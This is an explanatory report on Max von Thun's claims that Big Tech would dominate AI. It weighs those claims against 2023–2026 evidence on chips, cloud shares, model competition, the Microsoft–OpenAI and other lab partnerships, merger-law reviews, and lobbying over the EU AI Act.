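# Max von Thun on AI market concentration and Big Tech's power over AI governance

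## 2023: The argument that a few companies would control AI

Max von Thun directs Open Markets Institute Europe, the Brussels arm of an American think tank that campaigns against monopolies. Before that he advised British parliamentarians on economic policy and businesses on technology and competition policy, and ran research at the Centre for Entrepreneurs, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Max von Thun* profile page. He holds a postgraduate diploma in EU competition law, but he writes as an advocate, mostly in essays and policy reports. The institute wants governments to use competition policy far more aggressively because it believes concentrated private power harms democracy as well as customers. Radsch (2024), who directs the institute's journalism centre, told Oregon's legislators that it takes no corporate or government funding. Since 2023 von Thun has argued that Big Tech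 (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) is extending its dominance into AI.

AI products depend on a long supply chain that starts with specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The chips go into data centres, where most AI developers rent time from cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The chips and data centres together are usually called "compute". Developers use large amounts of compute and a huge body of text, images and other data to train foundation models, which are large, general models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, on which other people build many different applications. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and adapt them. The last layer is the applications, which range from chatbots to the button in an email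 program that drafts a reply. Economists call the layers near the chips "upstream" and those near the user "downstream", and a company that owns several layers is vertically integrated. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and puts Gemini into its own search engine.

Competition law (antitrust, in the United States) exists to keep companies under pressure from rivals, so that they can't freely raise prices or let quality slide. It forbids cartels and the abuse of a dominant position, and it lets authorities review mergers and block harmful ones. Being big is not an offence, but a high market share matters because it may be a sign of market power, the ability to offer worse terms without losing customers. A company with a high share may still lose it to one good rival, so economists ask whether the market is contestable, meaning that a newcomer with a better product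 could realistically win customers.

### The October 2023 essay

Von Thun made his case in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (2023), an essay for the website Tech Policy Press. Amazon had just announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the AI lab Anthropic, and he saw such deals as a way for Big Tech to corner the market. More broadly, he argued that the market for foundation models would become concentrated in a few companies even without such deals.

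Von Thun argued that very few companies have the cloud infrastructure, advanced chips, data and expertise that a cutting-edge model requires. He expected the number to shrink further because of three forces, which he named without explaining: economies of scale, network effects and lock-in. Economies of scale favor the company with the most users, because training a model is expensive but serving one more user costs little, so that company has the lowest training cost per user. Network effects occur when a product improves as more people use it. Lock-in is the expense and difficulty of leaving a service that one's work already depends on.

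He also argued that small, unknown companies had created new markets in the previous wave of digital technology, but that this time the incumbents have a head start because they already own the products people use every day. Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its office software, and Google was building generative AI into search. A startup with an equally good assistant has to persuade people to try it, while Microsoft only has to add a button to software they already use. This distribution advantage doesn't depend on scarce inputs, since it would help even a company with a mediocre model.

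Von Thun based his predictions about AI on the harms of the tech giants' existing dominance. Amazon, Apple and Google charge high fees to the traders and developers who depend on their stores, a few social media platforms spread disinformation and polarise their users, and the tech giants' hold on digital advertising has severely weakened the news business. He predicted that if the same companies controlled AI, they would use it to maximise screen time, collect more personal data and sharpen targeted advertising. They could overcharge app developers for access to clouds and models, or bury rival AI services in app stores and search results. He saw an early example in Microsoft's move to stop rivals from training generative AI on its search index. He also expected "critical industries and government services" to become exposed to single points of failure, and the companies to use their economic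 power to influence regulation.

Von Thun acknowledged uncertainty, writing that forecasting the market a decade out "is a fool's errand". He based his case for acting early on what had happened when regulators waited in other digital markets, so its strength depends a good deal on whether AI resembles them.

### Five inputs and a feedback loop

In October 2024, von Thun and Daniel Hanley, his colleague at the institute, set out the scarcity argument in more detail in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley 2024). They sorted the sources of advantage into computing power, data, capital, ecosystems and technical expertise. The Mozilla Foundation supported the work. Its subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, which competes with browsers from Google, Microsoft and Apple.

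On compute, they reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held roughly two-thirds of the cloud market, and that Nvidia designed and TSMC manufactured an estimated 80 to 95% of the most advanced chips. Nvidia's position also rests on CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, because switching to another maker's chips means rewriting a lot of code. When chips run short, the tech giants can outbid everyone else, and a startup that can't afford its own chips ends up looking for a sponsor.

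Capital was the simplest of the five. According to figures von Thun and Hanley collected, the Big Tech companies had about $414 billion in cash between them and could carry losses for years. Meta had sunk more than $40 billion into its virtual reality division. Under "Ecosystems" they repeated the 2023 argument about distribution with more examples, among them Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp and Apple's use of ChatGPT in Siri. On expertise they cited an April 2024 count of job postings, in which Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple had 501 openings for generative AI roles. OpenAI's inclusion rather weakens the point, because it was a young lab hiring alongside the giants.

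Much of the training material for large models is public, but cleaning and labelling it is expensive, and so is the legal risk of using copyrighted work. Big Tech also holds private data from search engines, social media and other services. Von Thun and Hanley also described a "data feedback loop", in which the developer of a popular AI service uses records of how people use it to improve the model. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers steer further training. The better model attracts more users, who generate more data, so newcomers start behind and fall further behind. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) later developed the idea with Google's search monopoly as the main case, arguing that market power increasingly comes from shaping who gets future data, more than from accumulating datasets.

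The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration*, an expert brief that von Thun published with Radsch and Michelle Nie in January 2025, covered much of the same material. The three authors also discussed harm to sustainability and proposed that governments regulate cloud computing as a public utility.

### Chips and cloud in 2026

These texts argue that a few companies own the compute, the money and the routes to users, and that, as a result, only a few companies will be able to make good AI models. The first claim has held up well, but the second has not, at least so far.

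Nvidia still dominates chips. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, an assessment for the European think tank cep, Küsters and Kullas (2026) put Nvidia's share at 80 to 92%. The 92% figure is shaky because its source counted graphics cards for PCs in early 2025. They also cite an estimate of 80 to 90% for AI training chips, in line with the 2024 figure.

Ownership of the chips has meanwhile become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data omit some owners, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share. It found that Google owned the most because of its TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Von Thun and Hanley argued in 2024 that the alternatives to Nvidia were coming mostly from Big Tech and would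 be "of little help" to anyone else. That was perhaps too pessimistic, since Küsters and Kullas consider TPUs a credible option for outside firms that want to rely less on Nvidia, although those firms would then rely on Google.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the cloud market has changed little since 2023. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, just before von Thun's essay came out, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), which used Synergy's data, reported shares of 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google in the third quarter of 2026, for a total of 61%. But the market had grown from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion, so the same share now means about two and a half times the revenue.

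Among the newcomers, SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had 3% of the market, and Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave had 2% each. Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas that many of the new entrants would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation. These shares cover all cloud services, including plain storage and web hosting. Epoch AI's figures are closer to what von Thun was worried about, and they moved in the direction he expected.

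Spending also grew. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts investment by the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By comparison, Küsters and Kullas cite figures showing that AI startups raised $192.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025.

### Models in 2026

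Model development, by contrast, has become more competitive. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also tracks what it calls the economic frontier, the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers on that frontier rose from 2 to 8, including specialised American and Chinese labs as well as Big Tech. A model typically stays there for a few months before a rival overtakes it.

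Prices also fell sharply. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), measured the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score and found a much steeper decline, about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from around 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

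Küsters and Kullas had shared von Thun's worry, describing foundation models in March 2024 as a "winner-takes-most" market. By January 2026 they had changed their minds, because OpenAI's early lead had eroded, Anthropic held 42% of the market for AI coding tools against OpenAI's 21%, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had matched GPT-4-class performance with an open-weight model at a fraction of the cost. Open-weight models have stayed close since. The best of them are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was leading the group on one index in early December 2026.

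This is a problem for the data feedback loop argument in particular. ChatGPT had a mass audience before its rivals did. If the loop were as strong as von Thun and Hanley expected, OpenAI should have pulled away by now, but it hasn't. One reason may be that user data matters less than they thought. DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on 600,000 synthetic examples, and developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which depends more on carefully designed tasks than on large numbers of chat logs. The OECD still lists feedback loops as a risk, so the mechanism may yet matter.

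Lock-in is harder to judge. Against the social media analogy, Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that people can't leave Facebook because their friends are there, whereas a business that sends text to a model and gets text back can switch provider by changing a setting. If the leading labs all raised prices, customers could fall back on open-weight models. But many customers don't behave that way. Küsters and Kullas cite a study of OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in which closed models took 80% of usage at six times the average price of open ones. Users often chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and better. An individual whose assistant remembers two years of conversations also can't easily take that history to a competitor.

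There are also some signs of consolidation in the consumer market. Three assistants, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, accounted for about 91% of usage in 2026, up from about 85% the year before, according to *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, an analysis by the economic consultancy Fideres. Only Gemini belongs to Big Tech, though, so this concentration is somewhat different from the kind von Thun predicted.

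Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the price war itself might end in concentration. In the market they describe, labs compete so hard on price that they barely cover the cost of running their models, while the fixed cost of training each new generation keeps growing. Sales leave little to pay for the next model, so labs need outside money, and the richest companies can hold out the longest. If so, the low prices of 2026 may not last. The OECD also worries that developers may offer their most capable models only to selected partners. It cites Anthropic, which restricted the release of its Mythos models for cybersecurity reasons.

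Others think the whole monopoly thesis has failed. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that regulators have investigated and markets have shifted, yet durable market power and demonstrable harm "remain elusive". Barnett (2026) likewise sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage, because the large platforms compete with one another across the whole supply chain and with specialists in each part of it. This is hard to fault as a description of the model market. But the absence of proven harm settles whether authorities have legal grounds to intervene now, while von Thun was forecasting where control of the inputs would lead. Figures such as Epoch AI's 71% still make that forecast hard to dismiss.

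Von Thun's best reply was already in the 2024 report. He and Hanley accepted that there might be plenty of competition among AI applications, but said that all of it depended on a consolidated set of upstream inputs. They included foundation models among those inputs, which now looks like a mistake, though the reply still works without them. Anyone who runs a free open-weight model has to buy or rent chips, and has to reach users through somebody's phone, browser or office software. Cheap models may even increase the dependence on compute. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more text per task than a chatbot, so the OECD warns that the total cost of using AI can rise while the unit price falls. It also finds that vertically integrated companies can favour their own services and make switching harder "even as model prices decline".

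The reply is stronger on compute than on distribution. Even on compute, a company that needs a cloud provider doesn't necessarily depend on a single one. Amazon lost three points of market share in the year to late 2026 and Google gained three, which suggests that providers do compete for customers. Küsters and Kullas also point out that renting gives small firms access to chips they could never buy. On distribution, OpenAI and Anthropic built two of the three leading consumer assistants without owning a search engine or a phone operating system. OpenAI has since begun to run other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, so it may become a gatekeeper itself, a possibility that von Thun and Hanley had left open. However, both labs grew on money and compute from Big Tech, and how independent that leaves them depends on the terms of the deals.

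## 2023 to 2026: Big Tech's partnerships with AI labs and merger law

In a typical partnership, a large company gives an AI lab money or computing time. In return it gets a stake in the lab, a big customer for its cloud, and better access to the lab's models than other companies have. Amazon's deal with Anthropic, which prompted von Thun's October 2023 essay, followed this pattern. Amazon got a minority stake, and its engineers and services got privileged access to the models. Anthropic committed to building, training and running its models on Amazon's cloud and chips, so part of the money was likely to return to Amazon as payment for computing.

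Von Thun called such deals an "insurance policy". If a tech giant's own models fail, it can keep its position by owning part of a successful lab and putting that lab's models into its products. He also likened the deals to "killer acquisitions". The term strictly means buying a potential rival to shut down its product, but von Thun used it more loosely. His examples were Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp and Google's purchase of YouTube, whose products survived but lost the chance to grow into independent competitors. A year later he and Hanley added the "reverse killer acquisition", in which the buyer drops its own project because it now has someone else's. The insurance comparison leads to a different prediction, that the buyer will keep building its own models.

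In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, but he was reinstated within days. The UK competition authority opened an investigation on 8 December. Von Thun wanted regulators to "move quickly to investigate these deals, including unwinding them if necessary", according to the Open Markets Institute's *Reuters* page. He also argued that the large firms had used such deals to "co-opt and neutralize potential rivals", according to the institute's *TIME* page.

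In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the AI lab Inflection, along with much of its staff. Von Thun and Hanley cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft would pay Inflection $650 million, and saw the deal as a way to acquire most of the startup's value without buying it. Suleyman went on to run Microsoft's own AI lab.

### The harms von Thun and Hanley expected

Von Thun and Hanley distinguished exclusive terms from merely privileged ones. OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, exclusively. Anthropic's deal with Amazon didn't appear to include that kind of restriction. Amazon and its cloud customers got fuller access to Anthropic's models than anyone else, but other customers could still use them.

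They thought both kinds of terms could do harm. If OpenAI can't buy computing elsewhere, other cloud companies can't compete for a very large customer, and prices probably rise. Privileged access is milder, but a company that gets a new model early, or with more features, still has an advantage over others.

They also expected the partners to compete less with each other. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for much of its money and compute, so it had "little, if any, incentive to compete aggressively" with Microsoft. Microsoft, with billions invested in OpenAI, would be reluctant to build competing frontier models. As an early sign, von Thun and Hanley pointed to Microsoft's retirement of its Cortana voice assistant after it launched Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's technology. This is weak evidence, because a company with an ageing assistant would probably replace it with a much better one no matter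 who made the technology.

Their last worry was that Microsoft could shape OpenAI's commercial strategy, research priorities and even day-to-day decisions without owning it. They thought Microsoft's financial ties to OpenAI gave it this influence, citing reports at the time that it had invested $13 billion, held a stake of close to 50% and had a right to 75% of OpenAI's profits.

These numbers are easy to misread because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. A large claim on the profits therefore didn't bring a matching share of the votes. Finding out how much power Microsoft had required reading the contracts and internal emails, which the UK authority spent 15 months doing.

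### The UK decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

The result was the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision of 5 March 2025. UK law recognises three levels of power over another company:

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy.
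- **De facto control** is the ability to determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes.
- **A controlling interest** is full legal control.

The authority can review a deal that takes a company to one of these levels or moves it up from a lower one. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two companies must together supply more than 25% of a product or service in the UK. The authority can act only within four months of the merger or of the important facts becoming public.

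Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and a further sum in October 2024. The authority didn't think the 2019 deal was worth investigating, because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. Microsoft briefed it on the $10 billion deal in February 2023, and the authority again chose not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft probably had material influence already and the new contract hadn't changed this. So a fairly small early investment helped a much larger one pass without review. By the end of 2023, the only question left was whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control. During the investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019. The admission carried little risk, since the deadline for reviewing that step had long passed.

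The authority first examined funding and governance. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and its votes covered little beyond the usual investor protections. In December 2023 it gained the right to send a non-voting observer, a right it gave up in July 2024. But internal documents showed that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's managers and had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. Microsoft got less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Altman might not have returned without its help, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. The authority concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but hadn't driven them.

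Microsoft had been OpenAI's only compute supplier for years, which gave it more leverage. The Competition and Markets Authority found that the exclusive supply arrangement had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and work with companies that used other clouds. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never happened. The Authority redacted much of the detail in its published decision, so it isn't clear how far Microsoft was responsible.

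There was also plenty of evidence that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. It had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft itself said directly targeted its business customers. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, mostly from investors other than Microsoft as far as the public record shows, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity, keeping only a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first but could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft didn't supply. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

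The authority decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft's control had not risen to a higher level, so there was no merger to review. The authority gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute, which had begun only six weeks earlier. An earlier decision might therefore have gone the other way, although the authority doesn't say so.

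Von Thun and Hanley were right that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's commercial strategy without buying the company. But they overstated its influence over research and daily business, since the authority found that OpenAI chose its own research and decided which models to develop.

The authority also didn't decide whether the partnership harmed competition. It wrote that its lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

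### Other reviews

The European Commission asked whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control of OpenAI, a stricter test than material influence. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said Microsoft had not, but added that "the story is not over", as The Decoder reported. The Commission then examined whether exclusivity clauses in the contract could hurt competitors. The ordinary rules on anticompetitive conduct allow authorities to investigate this regardless of who controls OpenAI.

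In *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, a survey for Tech Policy Press, Vaithyanathan (2026) counted eight transactions that authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law. The UK authority found that neither Amazon's partnership with Anthropic nor Microsoft's with the French lab Mistral was a merger it could review. Germany's authority concluded that Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI wasn't subject to merger control. Brazil's authority reached similar conclusions in 2026 on three deals, including Microsoft's with Mistral.

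The UK authority did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, then cleared it on the merits. Brazil ordered a merger review because the arrangement had the same economic substance as an ordinary acquisition. The EU's process, which relied on member states referring the case, ended without a review. The Inflection deal came closest to counting as a merger even though Microsoft bought no shares, probably because Microsoft took most of the lab at once, whereas it had built up its influence at OpenAI over several years.

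In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission opened a study in early 2024 and ordered five companies to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships. Such a study gathers evidence but can't block or undo a deal.

Vaithyanathan thinks the pattern reveals a weakness in merger law. Authorities look for control, while power over the labs comes from minority stakes, compute contracts and informal access to boards, each of which may fall short of control. Companies also know the legal threshold and can design their deals to stay below it. But she accepts that a test broad enough to cover these arrangements would also cover a lot of ordinary investment.

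There is also a good argument that the deals helped competition. The UK authority accepted that partnerships can give labs scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster. In 2019 OpenAI had hardly any products to sell, and without Microsoft's money it might never have become a serious challenger to Google. Von Thun and Hanley partly concede this when they write that independent AI startups can hardly survive without a sponsor. If that was true in 2023, unwinding the deals could have left fewer strong labs.

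The argument justifies the investments better than the exclusivity. A lab can need billions of dollars without having to promise to use only one cloud. Perhaps Microsoft wouldn't have invested so much without that promise, but by late 2024 OpenAI was able to raise large sums from others, which weakened the argument somewhat.

### Did OpenAI and Microsoft avoid competing?

The International Center for Law & Economics wants claims about harm to competition tested against what happens in the market. Claims about this partnership can be tested this way because the companies have published the main changes to their contract. OpenAI (2025) announced one set of terms in October 2025, and OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced another on 27 April 2026.

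| | 2023 contract | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for OpenAI | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | First refusal ends | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Other companies' access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud, with new products normally on Azure first |
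| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

The October 2025 terms also said that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people). Von Thun and Hanley had argued from incentives, since the precise terms of many deals were secret. The new wording suggests that the earlier contract had also restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently.

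Even so, there was already evidence against their prediction about Microsoft when they published it. In May 2024, five months before their report, Microsoft was training MAI-1, a large model that could compete with OpenAI's, according to TechYes' *Microsoft is building a large AI model that could rival OpenAI*. ChatGPT Enterprise, from August 2023, was also evidence against the other half of the prediction, that OpenAI would hold back.

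The rivalry became much more open in 2026. In June Microsoft released seven models of its own. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, described them as part of a plan for "long term self-sufficiency". Microsoft also offered them to outside developers through services such as OpenRouter, so it was competing with OpenAI for some customers as well as saving money on its own products. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that by July Microsoft was using its own models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps.

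In October 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2, a base model (one that has finished the first, most general stage of training). Suleyman told staff that it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much compute to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story.

Suleyman was a little more modest in public. In November he said that Microsoft's model had scored 0.819 on a test OpenAI had published, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. He called the result "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Faisal (2026) noted in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. Microsoft was still somewhat behind but clearly trying to catch up.

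This refutes the prediction that Microsoft and OpenAI would avoid competing, at least as a lasting effect of the partnership. Microsoft behaved more like the company in von Thun's 2023 essay that insures itself by continuing to develop its own models while holding a stake in another developer. Hiring Inflection's staff weakened one independent lab, but it also gave Microsoft the leader of the team that now competes with OpenAI.

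The harm to rival clouds has mostly ended as well. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* lists OpenAI's $38 billion compute agreement with Amazon, a reported $300 billion arrangement with Oracle, and deals with Google and CoreWeave. Marketing Edge reported that, after the April 2026 announcement, Amazon's chief executive said OpenAI's models would be available on Amazon's cloud within weeks. The companies' announcements present these changes as a commercial renegotiation, which supports those who thought regulators should leave the deals alone. But other clouds could not freely sell OpenAI's models until more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, and many businesses chose their first AI supplier during that time.

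### Who funds the labs now

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is also smaller than von Thun and Hanley reported. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, worth around $135 billion. Excluding the effect of recent funding rounds, the stake was 32.5%. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, so it remains financially tied to Microsoft.

Vaithyanathan concludes from the October 2025 terms that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft "never resolved into independence". That seems too strong given the April 2026 changes, which she doesn't discuss. OpenAI can now buy compute from several cloud providers and sell through any of them, so Microsoft can no longer hold it back simply by withholding compute.

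Anthropic has followed the same pattern. Microsoft and Nvidia invested in it in November 2025, and it pledged to spend at least $30 billion on Azure, according to Spyglass' *Collect Them All (AI Edition)* (2025). Amazon and Google, its older backers, have put in far more than the combined $6 billion that von Thun and Hanley reported in 2024. *Amazon’s $25 Billion Anthropic Bet and What Hyperscaler Vertical Integration Actually Means*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, puts Amazon's equity at $33 billion and Google's contribution at $40 billion in cash and compute. These totals are rough and may include money the companies have promised but not yet paid.

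A lab with four big backers can play them off against one another, unlike a lab with only one. The backers need the labs too. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, finds significant interdependence in both the OpenAI–Microsoft and Anthropic–Amazon deals. This makes it harder to argue that any single tech giant steers a leading lab.

Von Thun's broader point, that the labs rely on a small group of large companies, has held up much better. Several of these companies now do business with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft owns part of each, while Amazon funds Anthropic and sells compute to OpenAI. At least a dozen investors in a funding round that Anthropic announced in February 2026 also backed OpenAI, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by FOMO Daily. When one lab takes customers from the other, an investor in both gains less than an investor in only the winning lab,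 so it may have less reason to push them to compete on price.

These companies may also learn things that an ordinary competitor couldn't. Vaithyanathan warns that a company supplying a lab's compute can see how much the lab uses and perhaps what it plans to build. In a similar case, 凤凰网 reported that Suleyman told Microsoft's staff MAI-Base-2 had beaten OpenAI's model in a private comparison, which Microsoft made using technical information it had about OpenAI's models.

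## 2023 to 2026: Lobbying over the EU AI Act

In his October 2023 essay, von Thun also argued that the largest AI companies were starting to convert "their economic heft into regulatory influence". Policymakers tend to defer to these companies as experts, and he thought the companies used this to talk them into weaker rules. He complained that the European Union's AI Act, then in its last months of negotiation, put guardrails on AI "with little regard to the scale and power of the actors being regulated". Such rules would probably do little good, he wrote, and at worst would drive small companies out of the market and leave the incumbents stronger. He was harsher about the voluntary commitments governments had negotiated with large companies. He thought these had no force and were a case of corporate capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who are supposed to oversee it.

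The complaint about size was only partly fair to the final law. The AI Act lightens some burdens for small businesses and applies its strictest rules for models to the most powerful ones, which few companies can afford to build. But it sorts AI by use and capability, so a company's duties don't depend on its market share.

### The dispute over foundation models

Von Thun described the Act's hardest negotiation in a chapter for a March 2024 collection from the AI Now Institute, an American research group (von Thun, *To Innovate or to Regulate?*). The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned a few uses of AI (such as social scoring), put strict duties on "high-risk" uses (such as credit scoring), and left most others alone. Foundation models didn't fit this scheme, because one model can have thousands of uses, some risky and some not. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, lawmakers had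 to decide whether to put duties on the companies that build such models, or only on the companies that apply them to a particular use.

In March 2023 the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in charge of the bill proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June the Parliament had settled on milder rules, which would require developers of foundation models to identify foreseeable risks and developers of generative models to also publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the change to Big Tech, whose lobbyists were especially active that March. Lobbying may have caused the change, but the timing doesn't prove it. Some right-wing MEPs had objected that the March proposal would label many harmless activities high-risk.

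Industry wanted even less regulation. In June 2023 about 150 European companies, including Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken, signed an open letter warning that the Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Its initiators included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, an AI lab founded in Paris that spring. In September trade associations for large companies sent a similar letter.

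Google, Microsoft and Meta also sent detailed requests to national governments, some of which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained under freedom of information laws. Google wanted duties only for the most capable models, and only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. Few charities or startups could produce such a document, so this is a fairly direct example of companies using money to gain at least the chance to influence a law.

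In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace the binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct and to regulate applications more fully. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI "rather than in the technology itself". Microsoft had told the Commission much the same in March. Von Thun cited press reports that Mistral and the German lab Aleph Alpha had lobbied the French and German governments heavily. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

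The three governments failed to win the exemption. The deal of December 2023 kept binding duties in tiers, with transparency requirements for most general-purpose models (the Act's term for foundation models) and heavier duties for the most powerful ones, which might pose "systemic risk". Von Thun called the attempted exemption "ultimately unsuccessful" and credited the Parliament and civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl were more critical in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), writing that negotiators had severely watered down most of the binding obligations. These accounts are compatible, because the duties survived but lawmakers left much of their content to a code of practice that was still unwritten.

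### Counting meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted meetings about AI in 2023. MEPs registered 277 up to 12 October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 that year, including 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Vranken, a member of the group, gave the industry shares as 66% and 86% in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Industry's share of MEPs' meetings had been 56% between 2019 and 2022. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, two fewer than all civil society organisations together.

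These numbers show that industry had far more access than anyone else, but not what people said at the meetings, who requested them or whether they changed anyone's mind. The group searched the Parliament's register for terms such as "artificial intelligence", so it would have missed meetings that MEPs didn't register or labelled vaguely. "Industry" also includes European manufacturers and startups, whose interests differ from Google's. There is no obvious correct share of meetings for industry, since many companies will always lobby over a law that regulates them. Despite industry's access, the companies and governments that wanted to exempt foundation models failed.

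### Mistral and Microsoft

In late February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the Act, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership. Under the terms Microsoft published, it would supply computing for training and running Mistral's models and sell the models to its cloud customers. The companies would also explore building specialised models, including some for European governments. Microsoft invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, according to a Reuters story published by RTÉ, *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*.

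Before its deal with Microsoft, Mistral had warned lawmakers that strict rules would stop European startups from competing with American giants. Von Thun told Reuters that the deal "exposes as a farce Mistral's efforts to derail the AI Act" as a supposed European champion. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied. Kim van Sparrentak, an MEP who had worked on the Act, said that "European regulators have been played". Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, called Mistral's lobbying legitimate but thought the deal showed that the Parliament had been right to hold firm.

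Warso (2024), in *It's infrastructure, stupid*, also found the timing suspicious, but thought the deal mattered more as a sign that a European lab couldn't compete without another company's computers. This explanation doesn't require bad faith, since a lab short of compute would have talked to Microsoft whatever the law said. The overlap also doesn't show that Microsoft had any part in Mistral's lobbying. Von Thun made a point similar to Warso's in Jacobin's *Why Is Europe So Far Behind Silicon Valley?*, where he called the partnership a symptom of "huge structural concentration" in the tech sector. His charge of farce is a stronger criticism of Mistral's argument than of its motives. Mistral had presented regulation as the threat to European independence, but its need for compute was probably at least as large a problem.

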